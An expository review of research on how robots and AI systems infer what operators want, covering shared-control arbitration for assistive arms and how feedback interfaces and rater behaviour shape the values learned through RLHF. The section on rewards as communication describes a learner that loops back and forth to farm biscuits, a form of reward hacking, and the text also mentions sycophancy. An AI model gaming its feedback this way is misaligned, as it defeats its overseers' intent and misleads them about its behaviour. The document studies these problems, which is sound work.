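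Three absurd explanations of the owner's behaviour are very simple. The owner may want nothing and just happen to move this way. They may want each of these exact movements for its own sake and be perfect at getting what they want. Or they may want to avoid every one of these movements and always do the opposite of what they want. Each explanation adds little to a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the owner's biases and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are this simple in any reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that sensible ones are longer.

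Favoring the simplest explanation doesn't even let us distinguish a preference from its reverse. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, so the reversed explanation predicts the same behavior and is longer by only two minus signs. For example, an owner who wants to protect the laptop and is fairly good at it behaves the same way as one who wants to ruin it and is equally bad at that.

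Observing behaviour at a new desk doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the same absurd planners explain that behaviour too. The robot could resolve the earlier uncertainty, about whether the owner wants to protect the laptop or all electronics, by watching what happens with a phone on the desk.

In practice, no designer seriously considers an owner who is trying to ruin the laptop. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

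Choosing between explanations that are all sensible, like the three for the slow cup, is harder. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random errors, which favours preference as the explanation. But a joystick that slows the owner down every time doesn't produce random errors, so the robot will interpret the slowness as something the owner wants.

Other evidence can help if the designers accept a further assumption. If the owner moves the cup briskly when guiding the arm by hand, and their preferences don't change with the device, the slowness probably came from the joystick. The robot could also ask the owner what pace they prefer. An answer is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, but it is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they say about pace than that they steer well.

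### Modelling the operator's mistakes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, make one such assumption explicit. They suppose that people act sensibly given what they believe about the machine, even if those beliefs are wrong. In their model, the probability of an action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)]

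Here *s*′ is the situation the person expects to follow, *V* is how good the future looks from there, and *γ* sets how much the future counts. Reddy and colleagues calculate the expected value from how the person thinks the machine behaves, whereas most methods use how it really behaves.

Suppose the owner believes that holding the stick for a second moves the cup 10 centimetres, when it really moves it 15. The picture is delayed, so they can't correct the movement while it happens. To move the cup 30 centimetres, they hold the stick for three seconds, and the cup moves 45. A robot that assumes the owner understands the stick will conclude that they wanted to move it 45. If the robot had earlier observed them overshooting marked targets by 50%, it could work out that they wanted 30.

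The method must start with marked targets, which give the robot known goals, so that it can attribute errors to the person's beliefs. One task with a known goal is not enough, because its data would fit someone who believed that every movement of the stick led straight to the target. The breath-control test for sip-and-puff users served much the same purpose.

The method also needs an accurate model of the real machine, and it needs the user's beliefs to stay the same between calibration and use. If an owner gets better with the joystick, the calibration will no longer be valid, and the robot will keep correcting errors that they no longer make. The models of belief were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the tasks with continuous motion.

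Reddy and colleagues tested the method with twelve people who played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The game's nine possible landing sites served as the known goals. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then used this model of the players' assumptions to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose the control that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

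This shows that the model helped people, but not that it identified their actual beliefs. A player who understood the game perfectly but reacted late might press the same keys. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know how the machine works but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too complicated. The difference hardly matters for landing a spacecraft, since the same help works either way. It matters more when designers want to predict what someone will do with a better display or more time, because a late reaction may then disappear while a false belief remains.

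The researchers used only simulated users to test whether the method could recover unknown preferences. When they first learned the user's beliefs from known tasks, they could infer accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations. A method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together from the same demonstrations did better than chance but much worse than theirs, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

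In the cup example, the robot might calibrate by having the owner steer an empty cup to marked spots on a clear desk as fast as they comfortably can. If the owner is much slower beside the laptop than on an equally difficult path without one, the laptop is probably the reason. The owner may want the cup to move slowly there or may misjudge how quickly the arm can stop, so the robot would also need to test how well the owner judges its stopping distance.

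## How assistance fills in what the operator did not express

When Reddy's team helped people land a simulated spacecraft, the computer only had to learn from each player which of nine sites to land on. That takes at most 3.2 bits, far less than steering the craft requires. A narrow interface matters much less when the machine already has most of the information about what people are likely to want.

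### What a good guess saves

Let *W* be what the person wants and *K* the information the machine already has. On average, the interface has to carry only the conditional entropy, *H*(*W* | *K*), which is the uncertainty about *W* that remains given *K*. Suppose the robot arm has learned from other kitchens that only eight of the 1,024 ways to carry a cup are plausible here, all equally likely. The owner then has to supply 3 bits instead of 10.

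When the odds are lopsided, the operator needs to supply even less information on average. Suppose the arm can fetch either of two cups, and experience shows that operators want cup A 95 percent of the time and cup B 5 percent. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit at even odds. Only people who want cup A benefit, because by Shannon's definition a request for A carries 0.07 bits, while a request for B carries 4.3, more than it would at even odds.

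With a joystick, the operator supplies the extra bits by repeating the movement. Suppose a movement toward B is four times as likely from someone who wants B as from someone who wants A. The odds on B start at 1 to 19, and each such movement multiplies them by 4. B's probability is 17 percent after one movement, 46 percent after two and 77 percent after three. If the odds had started even, one movement would have raised it to 80 percent. If only one request in 1,000 were for B, it would take five movements to reach even odds.

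This resistance is reasonable if the starting odds are right. Out of every 23 first movements toward B, 19 would come from people who wanted A and pushed the stick the wrong way. The same odds can describe one person who wants B every twentieth day, or twenty people, one of whom wants B every day. If the robot can't tell the twenty people apart, the conditional entropy is the same in both cases, but in the second, one person has to insist every morning and the other nineteen never do.

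### From a guess to a movement

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) describes how shared autonomy systems usually infer the operator's goal. Designers list the possible goals and give the robot a value, *Q*, for how well each movement serves each goal. The robot treats the operator's movements as reward-rational choices, meaning that the operator is more likely to choose movements that better serve their goal, and updates the probability of each goal after every input.

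Once the robot has estimated the odds of each goal the operator might have, it has to act on them, usually by taking a weighted average of the operator's command and its own. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports a user study indicating that the weight on the robot's command should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

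Blending two good commands can produce a bad one. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee, and its owner steers left around a laptop while the robot steers right. If the two commands are weighted equally, the coffee passes straight over the laptop.

A method by Javdani and colleagues, which Aronson and Short analyse, treats the stick purely as evidence of what the owner wants and picks the movement with the highest expected value over all the possible goals. Suppose two cups stand ahead of the arm, A to the left and B to the right. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead brings the hand 8 centimetres closer to both. Moving the same distance directly toward A brings it 10 centimetres closer to A but only 2.8 closer to B. If the cups are equally likely, going straight ahead gains 8 centimetres on average and heading for A gains 6.4, so the robot can help before it is clear which cup the owner wants.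 If A is 95 percent likely, heading for A gains 9.6 on average, so the robot turns left.

The method cuts the time and effort people need to reach a goal. But as a shortcut, it plans as if the goal will be known after the next step, so it assigns no value to a question that would only reveal the goal.

### Movements that no input can produce

Aronson and Short examine what kind of machine the person is now operating, regardless of what the assistance is meant to do. Under Javdani's method, evidence for a goal accumulates without limit. If each movement is four times as likely under one goal as under the other, it adds 2 bits to the favoured goal's lead. An operator who makes ten movements toward A and then changes their mind needs ten toward B to get back to even odds.

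Aronson and Short suggest making the robot forget gradually by multiplying the old lead by a number *k* below 1 at each step before adding the new evidence. With *k* at 0.8, A's lead can never exceed 10 bits, and four movements toward B reverse it however long the owner spent heading for A. Forgetting also gradually erases what the robot knew at the start. They leave the question of whether users like the result to future studies.

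Forgetting doesn't remove the other limit Aronson and Short found, which is that the robot only makes movements that are best for some mix of the listed goals. The owner can't use the stick to produce any others. With two cups on an open desk, the assistance drives the hand toward the straight line between them. Once the hand reaches it, the owner can change where on the line the hand settles by changing the odds, but can't move it off the line. An owner who wants to rinse a spoon at the sink behind the arm can't get the hand there. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car whose speed you can control only through cruise control.

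Blending leaves people some direct control as long as the robot's weight stays below 1. But in most systems the weight gets close to 1 when the robot is confident, and it can be confident about the wrong list.

### Doing better and feeling less in control

People can dislike assistance even when the robot has the right goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to steer a seven-joint arm toward a can. The can was the only goal, and the robot had its exact position. The researchers set the robot's weight in the shared control at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which.

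As the weight rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less as if they were causing its movements. Across trials, longer paths correlated with a stronger feeling of control (0.52). Collier and colleagues explain this with a theory from cognitive science, in which people compare what they expected an action to do with what it did. Even a robot that goes straight to the correct can breaks that expectation if the person was steering around to it from the side. In some trials with a high weight, the path was nearly optimal and the feeling of control was above neutral, so the conflict is only a tendency.

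The same people then set the weight with a dial. The average weight was at or near 0.5 in 54 percent of 192 trials, around 1 in 20 percent, and 0 in 5 percent. This is weak evidence that people prefer an equal weighting, because the dial started at 0.5 and people did not move it in two-thirds of the trials.

Earlier work that Collier and colleagues cite is more informative, because it involved people who need such robots. Over three weeks, people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of an assistive arm with full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

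Bowman, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *An Intent-based Task-aware Shared Control Framework for Intuitive Hands Free Telemanipulation*, point out that the robot's confidence usually peaks near the object, so it takes most control just as the person is shaping the grasp, and may use a stock grasp that looks nothing like theirs. Identifying the object also doesn't establish what the person wants to do with it. The same grip can be used to move a cup or to hand it to someone, and a robot that has correctly inferred "cup" may still hold it in a way that makes the next step awkward.

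Part of the dissatisfaction comes from how the system presents information to the operator. Belsare and colleagues asked 25 people to choose among plain teleoperation, assistance that hid its guess about what the operator wanted, and four versions that revealed the guess by sight or sound. Only one or two people preferred plain teleoperation, depending on the task, and only one or two preferred the hidden guess. The other 22 preferred a version that revealed it, but they disagreed about how much it should show. The detailed visual display was the choice of 52 percent of participants for putting things on shelves, and 48 percent chose the sparse one for sorting.

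*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports similar satisfaction with a system that highlights the goal it has inferred and shows how much it is helping. During a cursor-moving trial, the weight given to the system's assistance rose from about 0.28 to 0.74. A few of the 12 participants still preferred to work unassisted.

### Letting uncertainty set the level of help

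Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, a paper from October 2026, tie the robot's authority directly to the entropy of its belief about the goal. They divide the entropy by its largest possible value, which gives a number *Ĥ* between 0 and 1. Several times a second, the robot then looks for the motion that minimises, roughly,

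*Ĥ* × (distance from the person's command) + (1 − *Ĥ*) × (average distance from the goals, weighted by their probability)

When every goal is equally likely, *Ĥ* is 1 and the person has full control. When one goal is certain, *Ĥ* is 0 and the robot goes there by itself. Applied to the two cups, and leaving out some smoothing, the rule gives the robot these shares of control as the owner keeps pushing toward B:

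| Movements toward B | Probability of B | Robot's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.64 |

An unexpected movement lowers the robot's confidence and so returns control to the owner, which is what someone with a rare wish needs. But the robot has most of the control before the owner touches the stick. In the experiment, it started from equal odds.

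Twenty people used a game controller to steer a robot as it picked three items out of a box in a set order. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen, and the robot combined this with their steering to infer which item they were targeting. It reached 90 percent confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. Of the two rival methods, one weighed all the candidates by distance, and the other left the person in control until the gripper came near a goal the researchers had specified in advance.

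| | Entropy sets control | Robot takes over near a preset goal | Distance sets control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| "I felt I was in control", out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The new method was much faster than the better rival without making people feel significantly less in control, although the robot's average share was 0.68 instead of 0.23. This looks better than Collier's results, but the study had no condition without help, and everyone wanted an item on the robot's list. Genua and colleagues also haven't yet tested how much of the gain came from the eye tracker. Gaze is an extra command channel that requires no effort from the operator, so part of the improvement may come from more information rather than better guessing.

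A robot can be sure of the person's goal and still be unable to reach it. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) therefore multiplies the robot's confidence in the goal by its confidence in its own skill. To estimate skill, the robot generates four possible motions for the same situation and measures how widely they spread and how jerky they are. If it is 90 percent sure of the goal but only 30 percent sure of its skill, a rule that uses goal confidence alone gives it 92 percent of the control. The combined rule gives it 34 percent, and less if the person is steering the other way.

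Twelve people moved and stacked small blocks, with 48 attempts per method:

| | All attempts | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 83% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 10% | – |
| Confidence in the goal only | 44% | 25% |
| Confidence in goal and skill | 92% | 83% |

Assistance based on the goal alone did far worse than no assistance, because it took control whenever it had inferred the person's goal, even when it was about to fumble. The best method beat manual control by only four attempts in 48, and people always used manual control first, when they had the least practice. They rated the two about equally, at 3.66 and 3.96 out of 5, and rated manual control higher on several questions. Du and colleagues suggest that the robot's way of doing a task may differ from the person's even when both work.

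### Brain signals with a copilot

Assistance can help most where the command channel is worst. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a weak, noisy version of brain activity, so people who steer with them often miss. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) added software that infers the user's target. Three people without impairments and one with paralysis used it to move a cursor to targets on a screen and to have a robot arm move blocks. With assistance, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the unassisted rate and finished the block task, which they couldn't complete unassisted, in about six and a half minutes.

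The copilot improves performance without reading more from the brain. A hit still shows which of the displayed targets the person chose, but the software supplies much of the route, and for the arm, a camera finds the blocks. This helps anyone who wants one of those blocks, but it is little evidence of how well the same signal would express a goal that wasn't among the software's candidates.

### A joystick that follows learned patterns

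Past data can also change what the joystick does. In an example from *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, an operator using ordinary mode switching must change modes at least four times to cut and pick up a piece of tofu. During these motions, the arm's joints move together in a few regular patterns. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) learned those patterns from past data and assigned them to the joystick in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*.

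They start with recordings of related tasks, perhaps from a caregiver who guided the arm by hand. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each recorded movement of all the joints into two numbers. Another, the decoder, has to rebuild the full movement from those two numbers and the arm's current position. After training, the stick replaces the encoder:

*a* = *φ*(*z*, *s*)

Here *z* is the stick's position, given as two numbers, *s* is the state of the robot, *φ* is the decoder, and *a* is the movement of all the joints. In a pouring task, one axis of the stick might move the cup while keeping it level, and the other might tip it.

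Giving the decoder the robot's state matters a great deal, because the same push of the stick should mean "pour" when the arm holds a glass and something else when the gripper is empty. In a simulation, a five-joint arm controlled by a single number had to follow a wave. Decoders that used the state had 1 to 4 percent of the error of a standard linear method, while decoders without it did no better than that method. The stick still carries no more bits, so the decoder supplies the rest from the recordings and the situation.

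People completed eating and cooking tasks more efficiently this way. Two disabled adults who use assistive devices every day cut tofu and assembled a dessert faster and more accurately than they did with mode switching. The later work adds shared autonomy because, without it, a small slip of the joystick can carry the fork away from the food. It also has users answer a few questions about what each joystick direction should do.

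Losey and colleagues define a controllable system as one in which the joystick can move the robot between any two states *in the recordings*. The definition doesn't guarantee that the robot can reach states outside them. If the recordings contain only full cups, the decoder may have no setting that turns an empty cup upside down over the sink. With mode switching, the operator could still do this, though slowly and tediously. If the learned patterns leave the motion out, the operator can't command it, even with practice.

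*Semi-Autonomous Teleoperation via Learning Non-Prehensile Manipulation Skills* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in Losey's work did not clearly prefer the method over conventional control, and attributes this to the limited freedom. It adds that users can't see the whole motion a push will lead to. Park and Chai's system shows several possible paths for clearing obstacles on a screen and lets the operator pick one. Five beginners cleared the way faster with it than with a keyboard and rated it higher on most questions, but found the keyboard more predictable. The display lets the operator see the robot's plans but adds no new ones, and choosing among four paths conveys only 2 bits.

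The limits of a learned pattern can also be accidental. Rajapakshe and colleagues build a tube-shaped region from two demonstrations, and the user steers within it while the arm moves along it. In pilot tests of loading laundry, clothes hung over the rim of the drum, and people pushed the stick to press them further in. The robot didn't respond as they expected, because the demonstrators had kept away from the drum for fear of hitting it and had unintentionally set a boundary there. The researchers then let the arm move slightly outside the tube, after which it returns to the edge within about 5 centimetres.

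### Short instructions and missing details

Language relies on shared knowledge more than joystick control does. A person who says "Put the cup on the coaster" doesn't mention keeping the cup upright, going around the laptop, or letting go at the end, because any listener would fill these in. The instruction works as long as the listener's defaults match the speaker's.

Language models often fail to meet requirements that developers leave unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked at requirements that matter to users but that developers leave out of their instructions, and found that models met 41 percent of them. Instructions that left requirements out were also twice as likely to stop working properly when the developer changed the wording or moved to another model. Newer models probably meet more unstated requirements, but which ones they meet still depends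 on the model in use.

People can add missing details later, but by then a model may have built on its own assumptions. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Average performance across six kinds of task fell by 39 percent. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models did about 95 percent as well as with the original instruction, so the pieces contained enough information. The models tended to guess missing details early, attempt a full answer, and then rely on it. This resembles shared autonomy, where evidence accumulates and the operator has to work against everything the robot has already inferred.

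Agents would avoid some of this by asking first. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on software problems with details removed, while a simulated user held the full description. Agents that could question the user did significantly better. But the models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask at the right time. People who approve 97 percent of an agent's requests may also be less patient with questions than a simulated user, which answers every one.

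### When to guess, when to ask and when to let go

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the arm is 95 percent sure that the owner wants cup A, and a question takes 3 seconds of the owner's time. If swapping a wrong cup takes 20 seconds, guessing wastes 1 second on average, so the arm should fetch A without asking. If the owner has instead asked it to empty a cup into the sink, and making fresh coffee takes five minutes, guessing wastes 15 seconds on average, so the arm should ask. Similarly, a software agent can edit a draft without asking but check before it overwrites the only copy of a file.

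This works when the robot gives the owner's goal a low probability, but it fails when the goal isn't on the robot's list, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. Suppose the owner steers toward the sink, and the robot expects such a movement 2 percent of the time from someone who wants cup A and 1 percent of the time from someone who wants cup B. Neither goal fits well, but cup A fits better, so its probability rises from 95 to 97 percent. Under the entropy rule, the robot's share of control also rises, from 0.71 to 0.83. If the owner then pushes harder toward the sink, the robot becomes even more confident that the goal is cup A. Asking the owner "Cup A or cup B?" would not help either, since both answers are wrong.

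The movement had only about a 2 percent chance under either goal, which is evidence of a mistake, and several such movements in a row would be very unlikely from anyone who wanted a cup. Designers can have the robot check this probability before it compares the goals. Du and colleagues mention an earlier system that learns from repeated use and returns control when the user attempts something unfamiliar. Another gives the user full control in such cases and adds the new goal to its list after a few demonstrations. The owner can then get the arm to the sink, but has to steer it there without help the first few times, slowly and one mode at a time.

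## How interface design affects the values a system learns

A robot with only two cups on its list treats every push of the stick as a request for one of them, even a push toward the sink. An agent that learns values from feedback can go wrong in a similar way. Feedback rules out some of the values its overseer might hold, and the agent has to pick among the rest. The argument that an interface limits what a system can learn runs like this:

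1. The agent learns what the overseer wants only from the signals it receives.
2. If two sets of values would lead the overseer to send the same signals, those signals can't show which set the overseer holds.
3. The agent has to act anyway, so its defaults settle the matter. A default is whatever the agent assumes when feedback doesn't decide, such as its designers' model of how people choose.
4. The design of the interface therefore determines which values feedback can teach.

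Few modern systems depend on a single channel, so the claim about signals is too strong if it refers to only one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company considers when rewarding a language model's answers, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. The model is also trained on a great deal of text about what people want before anyone gives it feedback. One source can supply what another leaves out, so the claim applies to all of them together.

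Bayes' rule implies that an agent can't distinguish two sets of values that produce identical signals, assuming designers know which signals each set would produce. Often they don't, and the same person with the same values may answer differently when the question or the buttons change. The agent can then learn different values from that person depending on the interface.

### Whether defaults do harm

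A language model that is told about coffee and a laptop and then protects every electronic device is filling a gap with a default assumption, one most owners would welcome. The language models in Ashkinaze's test had a worse default. They mostly treated a surface feature as what the user cared about when the evidence fitted a deeper value just as well.

Some of the agents that Metz and colleagues trained performed well even though their learned rewards matched the true reward poorly. But those agents were tested in the environments they had trained in, so the results don't show how well they would do in unfamiliar situations.

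Bad defaults are serious mainly because the overseer can't correct them through the interface that left the agent to rely on them. If a robot assumes that only laptops matter, and its clips show no other device, the owner's answers can't change that assumption. The owner can't confirm a good default this way either. An agent may have the right values without its overseer having taught them, but the overseer would need another channel to find out.

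### What people mean by a reward

Some defaults concern what a signal means. Standard reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity to collect. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who give rewards think of them that way.

Ho and colleagues describe a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path to the house and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If the path is five steps long and Fido takes biscuits as a sign that he is doing the right thing, he walks to the door and gets five. If he wants as many biscuits as possible, he stops short of the door, steps back, steps forward again for another biscuit, and repeats this for as long as the biscuits last. The researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by giving a biscuit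 only at the door, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

People who thought of rewards as incentives would avoid creating cycles of actions that a learner could repeat to collect more reward, or would remove them once the learner began to exploit them. In three experiments, people gave feedback on single actions by virtual dogs, trained a virtual dog programmed to improve over time, and taught learning algorithms that treated rewards either as incentives or as messages. In all three, people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as messages about what was correct.

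This comparison tests a default directly: the same biscuits teach one learner the route and send another back and forth forever. The second learner fails because of how it interprets the feedback channel. The owner's feedback is honest and consistent, and more of it would only strengthen the habit.

People also use a reward button in ways its designers didn't intend. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people training a simulated robot used rewards both to respond to what it had just done and to direct what it should do next. The owner of the coffee cup might press the button as the robot's hand approaches the cup, meaning "yes, that one". A robot that treats every press as feedback on past actions will credit whatever movement came just before.

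Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that it could take guidance as well. In a second study, the robot learned significantly better on several measures. They later added a button just for encouragement, and people who had it were less inclined to use the evaluation channel for that purpose. Separate buttons make each signal easier to interpret, but they give the teacher one more decision to make each time.

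What people mean by pressing a button may change over time, even if the button is well labelled. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people adjusted how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. If designers fitted their interpretation of the feedback to the first ten minutes of teaching, it could be out of date after an hour.

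### Two ways to prefer a path

Comparisons between clips of behavior raise the same problem. Most reward learning methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, known as its partial return. But people may instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were. Regret measures this as the reward lost by not making the best possible decisions, including reward lost after the clip ends.

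Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, illustrate the difference with a delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Suppose it starts five squares from the goal, with a coin two squares away in the opposite direction. The best plan is to ignore the coin and drive to the goal, for a score of 45. Two clips each show two moves:

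| | Clip toward the coin | Clip toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip (partial return) | −1 | −2 |
| Best score still available afterwards | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Under the usual model of comparisons, someone who judges by partial return picks the coin clip about 73 percent of the time, while someone who wants the same things but judges by regret picks the goal clip about 95 percent of the time. If the agent assumes partial return when the person is judging by regret, it may conclude from the rejected coin that coins are bad, or that squares near the goal are valuable in themselves.

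Researchers usually respond to this by looking for a model that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model. They fixed the reward and taught it to all participants, so that differences between groups would come from how people turned the reward into preferences. Then they changed the interface or the training:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
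|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to work it out themselves | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught them in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

People who saw the numbers followed them without being told to. This shows only that people can be influenced. The method isn't practical, because displaying the numbers requires knowing the true reward, which nobody does in practice.

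People can be taught to calculate partial return or regret, but the regret lessons did not carry over to a second game with a spaceship and different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue, because calculating regret is hard work and the people who had learned it reported more trouble staying focused. People who had no lessons also leaned toward regret already, which left less room for a shift.

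The easiest change was to the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect, and that effect was small.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated this test, with ten people per group, in a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. A lucky exit can make a bad decision turn out well, so regret differs here from a third standard, which counts how good the situation is when the clip ends. They meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people toward this third standard, but it moved answers significantly toward regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

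Agents generally behaved better when the answers they learned from fitted their assumptions more closely. The exception was partial return. People who had learned to judge by it did follow it more closely, but agents trained on their answers did worse than agents trained on the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the limited identifiability of rewards under partial return.

The game illustrates one such limit. Both clips in a comparison contain the same number of moves, so adding 2 points to every move raises both totals equally and doesn't change which clip a rater prefers. But each move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best plan is to drive around forever without reaching the goal. Raters who compare point totals can't rule out this scoring, even if they follow their instructions perfectly, but raters who judge by regret can, because they consider what could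 happen after the clip ends.

The evidence for the practical methods is weaker than the significance levels suggest. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the tests compared individual answers, so one unusual participant could account for dozens of data points. Still, people who had learned the same reward gave measurably different data when the researchers changed a few words on the screen. With real raters, nobody knows the reward, so a designer who rewrites the question can't easily check whether the new wording changed how people expressed their values or which values came to mind.

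### Answers without a settled preference

Some raters may have no preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the feedback used in RLHF does not reflect genuine preferences. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions they have no opinion about and form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters also interpret criteria differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

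Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types:

- Non-attitudes, where the rater has no view and answers anyway.
- Constructed preferences, which the rater forms while answering and which may change with the context.
- Measurement artefacts, such as answers from someone who misread the task.
- Genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable over time and across wordings.

They think developers should find out which type of answer they have collected before working out how to combine the answers. If an answer is a non-attitude, meaning the person had no real opinion on the question, more training only fits the model more closely to an arbitrary response.

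To see how often people rate inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had scored very similar material twice on a 100-point scale. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and answer. One person scored the chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, though another reader might sort them differently.

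In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36 percent. That overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers expected the requests in 392 of the 673 pairs to differ in harm. In the other 281 pairs, which asked for the same thing in different words, 29 percent of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

Only some of this inconsistency distorts what a system learns. For two wordings of a request about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. The inconsistencies cancelled out, so using more raters would solve the problem. For two wordings of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. Using more raters there would measure the effect of the wording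 more precisely but would not remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

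The paper also includes a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of requests that differed only in wording. Ratings shifted by 17.7 points on average, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. The paper reports that only two people, about 13 percent, changed any score by 15 points or more, which fits poorly with such a large average. The survey adds little to the evidence from the datasets.

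One could argue that someone who picks an answer in 75 percent of contexts weakly prefers it, and that a reward model can reasonably learn this preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the changing context brings out different legitimate considerations, but they object to treating an effect of word order, or an answer given without an opinion, as a weak preference.

When people form a judgement while answering, the interface helps to produce the value that the agent learns. Such constructed preferences also change the argument about interfaces, which is otherwise about which existing values reach the agent.

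### Scores and choices can disagree

The format of the answer matters as well as the wording. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option yet give a higher number to the one they rejected.

Whether people see options together or separately can have a similar effect. In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, but anyone can see a torn cover. An owner who scores a single clip of the robot arm might likewise notice a jerky start and give little weight to the arm's distance from the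 laptop, which is easier to judge with two clips side by side.

Ratings of AI answers show the same conflict. In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared the preferences implied by people's ratings with the choices people made between two answers, and found that the two differed in about 60 percent of cases. People tended to rate denser answers higher, but to favour accuracy when comparing two answers. Models trained on choices beat models trained on ratings when judges evaluated them by choosing between answers, but not when judges gave ratings.

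Developers sometimes collect detailed feedback and then discard most of it. Lambert describes early RLHF work in which raters compared two answers on an 8-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. Each rating can carry 3 bits. Before training the reward model, the developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers, which carries at most 1 bit, so the reward model received no information about how strongly the raters preferred an answer. Lambert adds that researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes to an interface affect what people do with a model.

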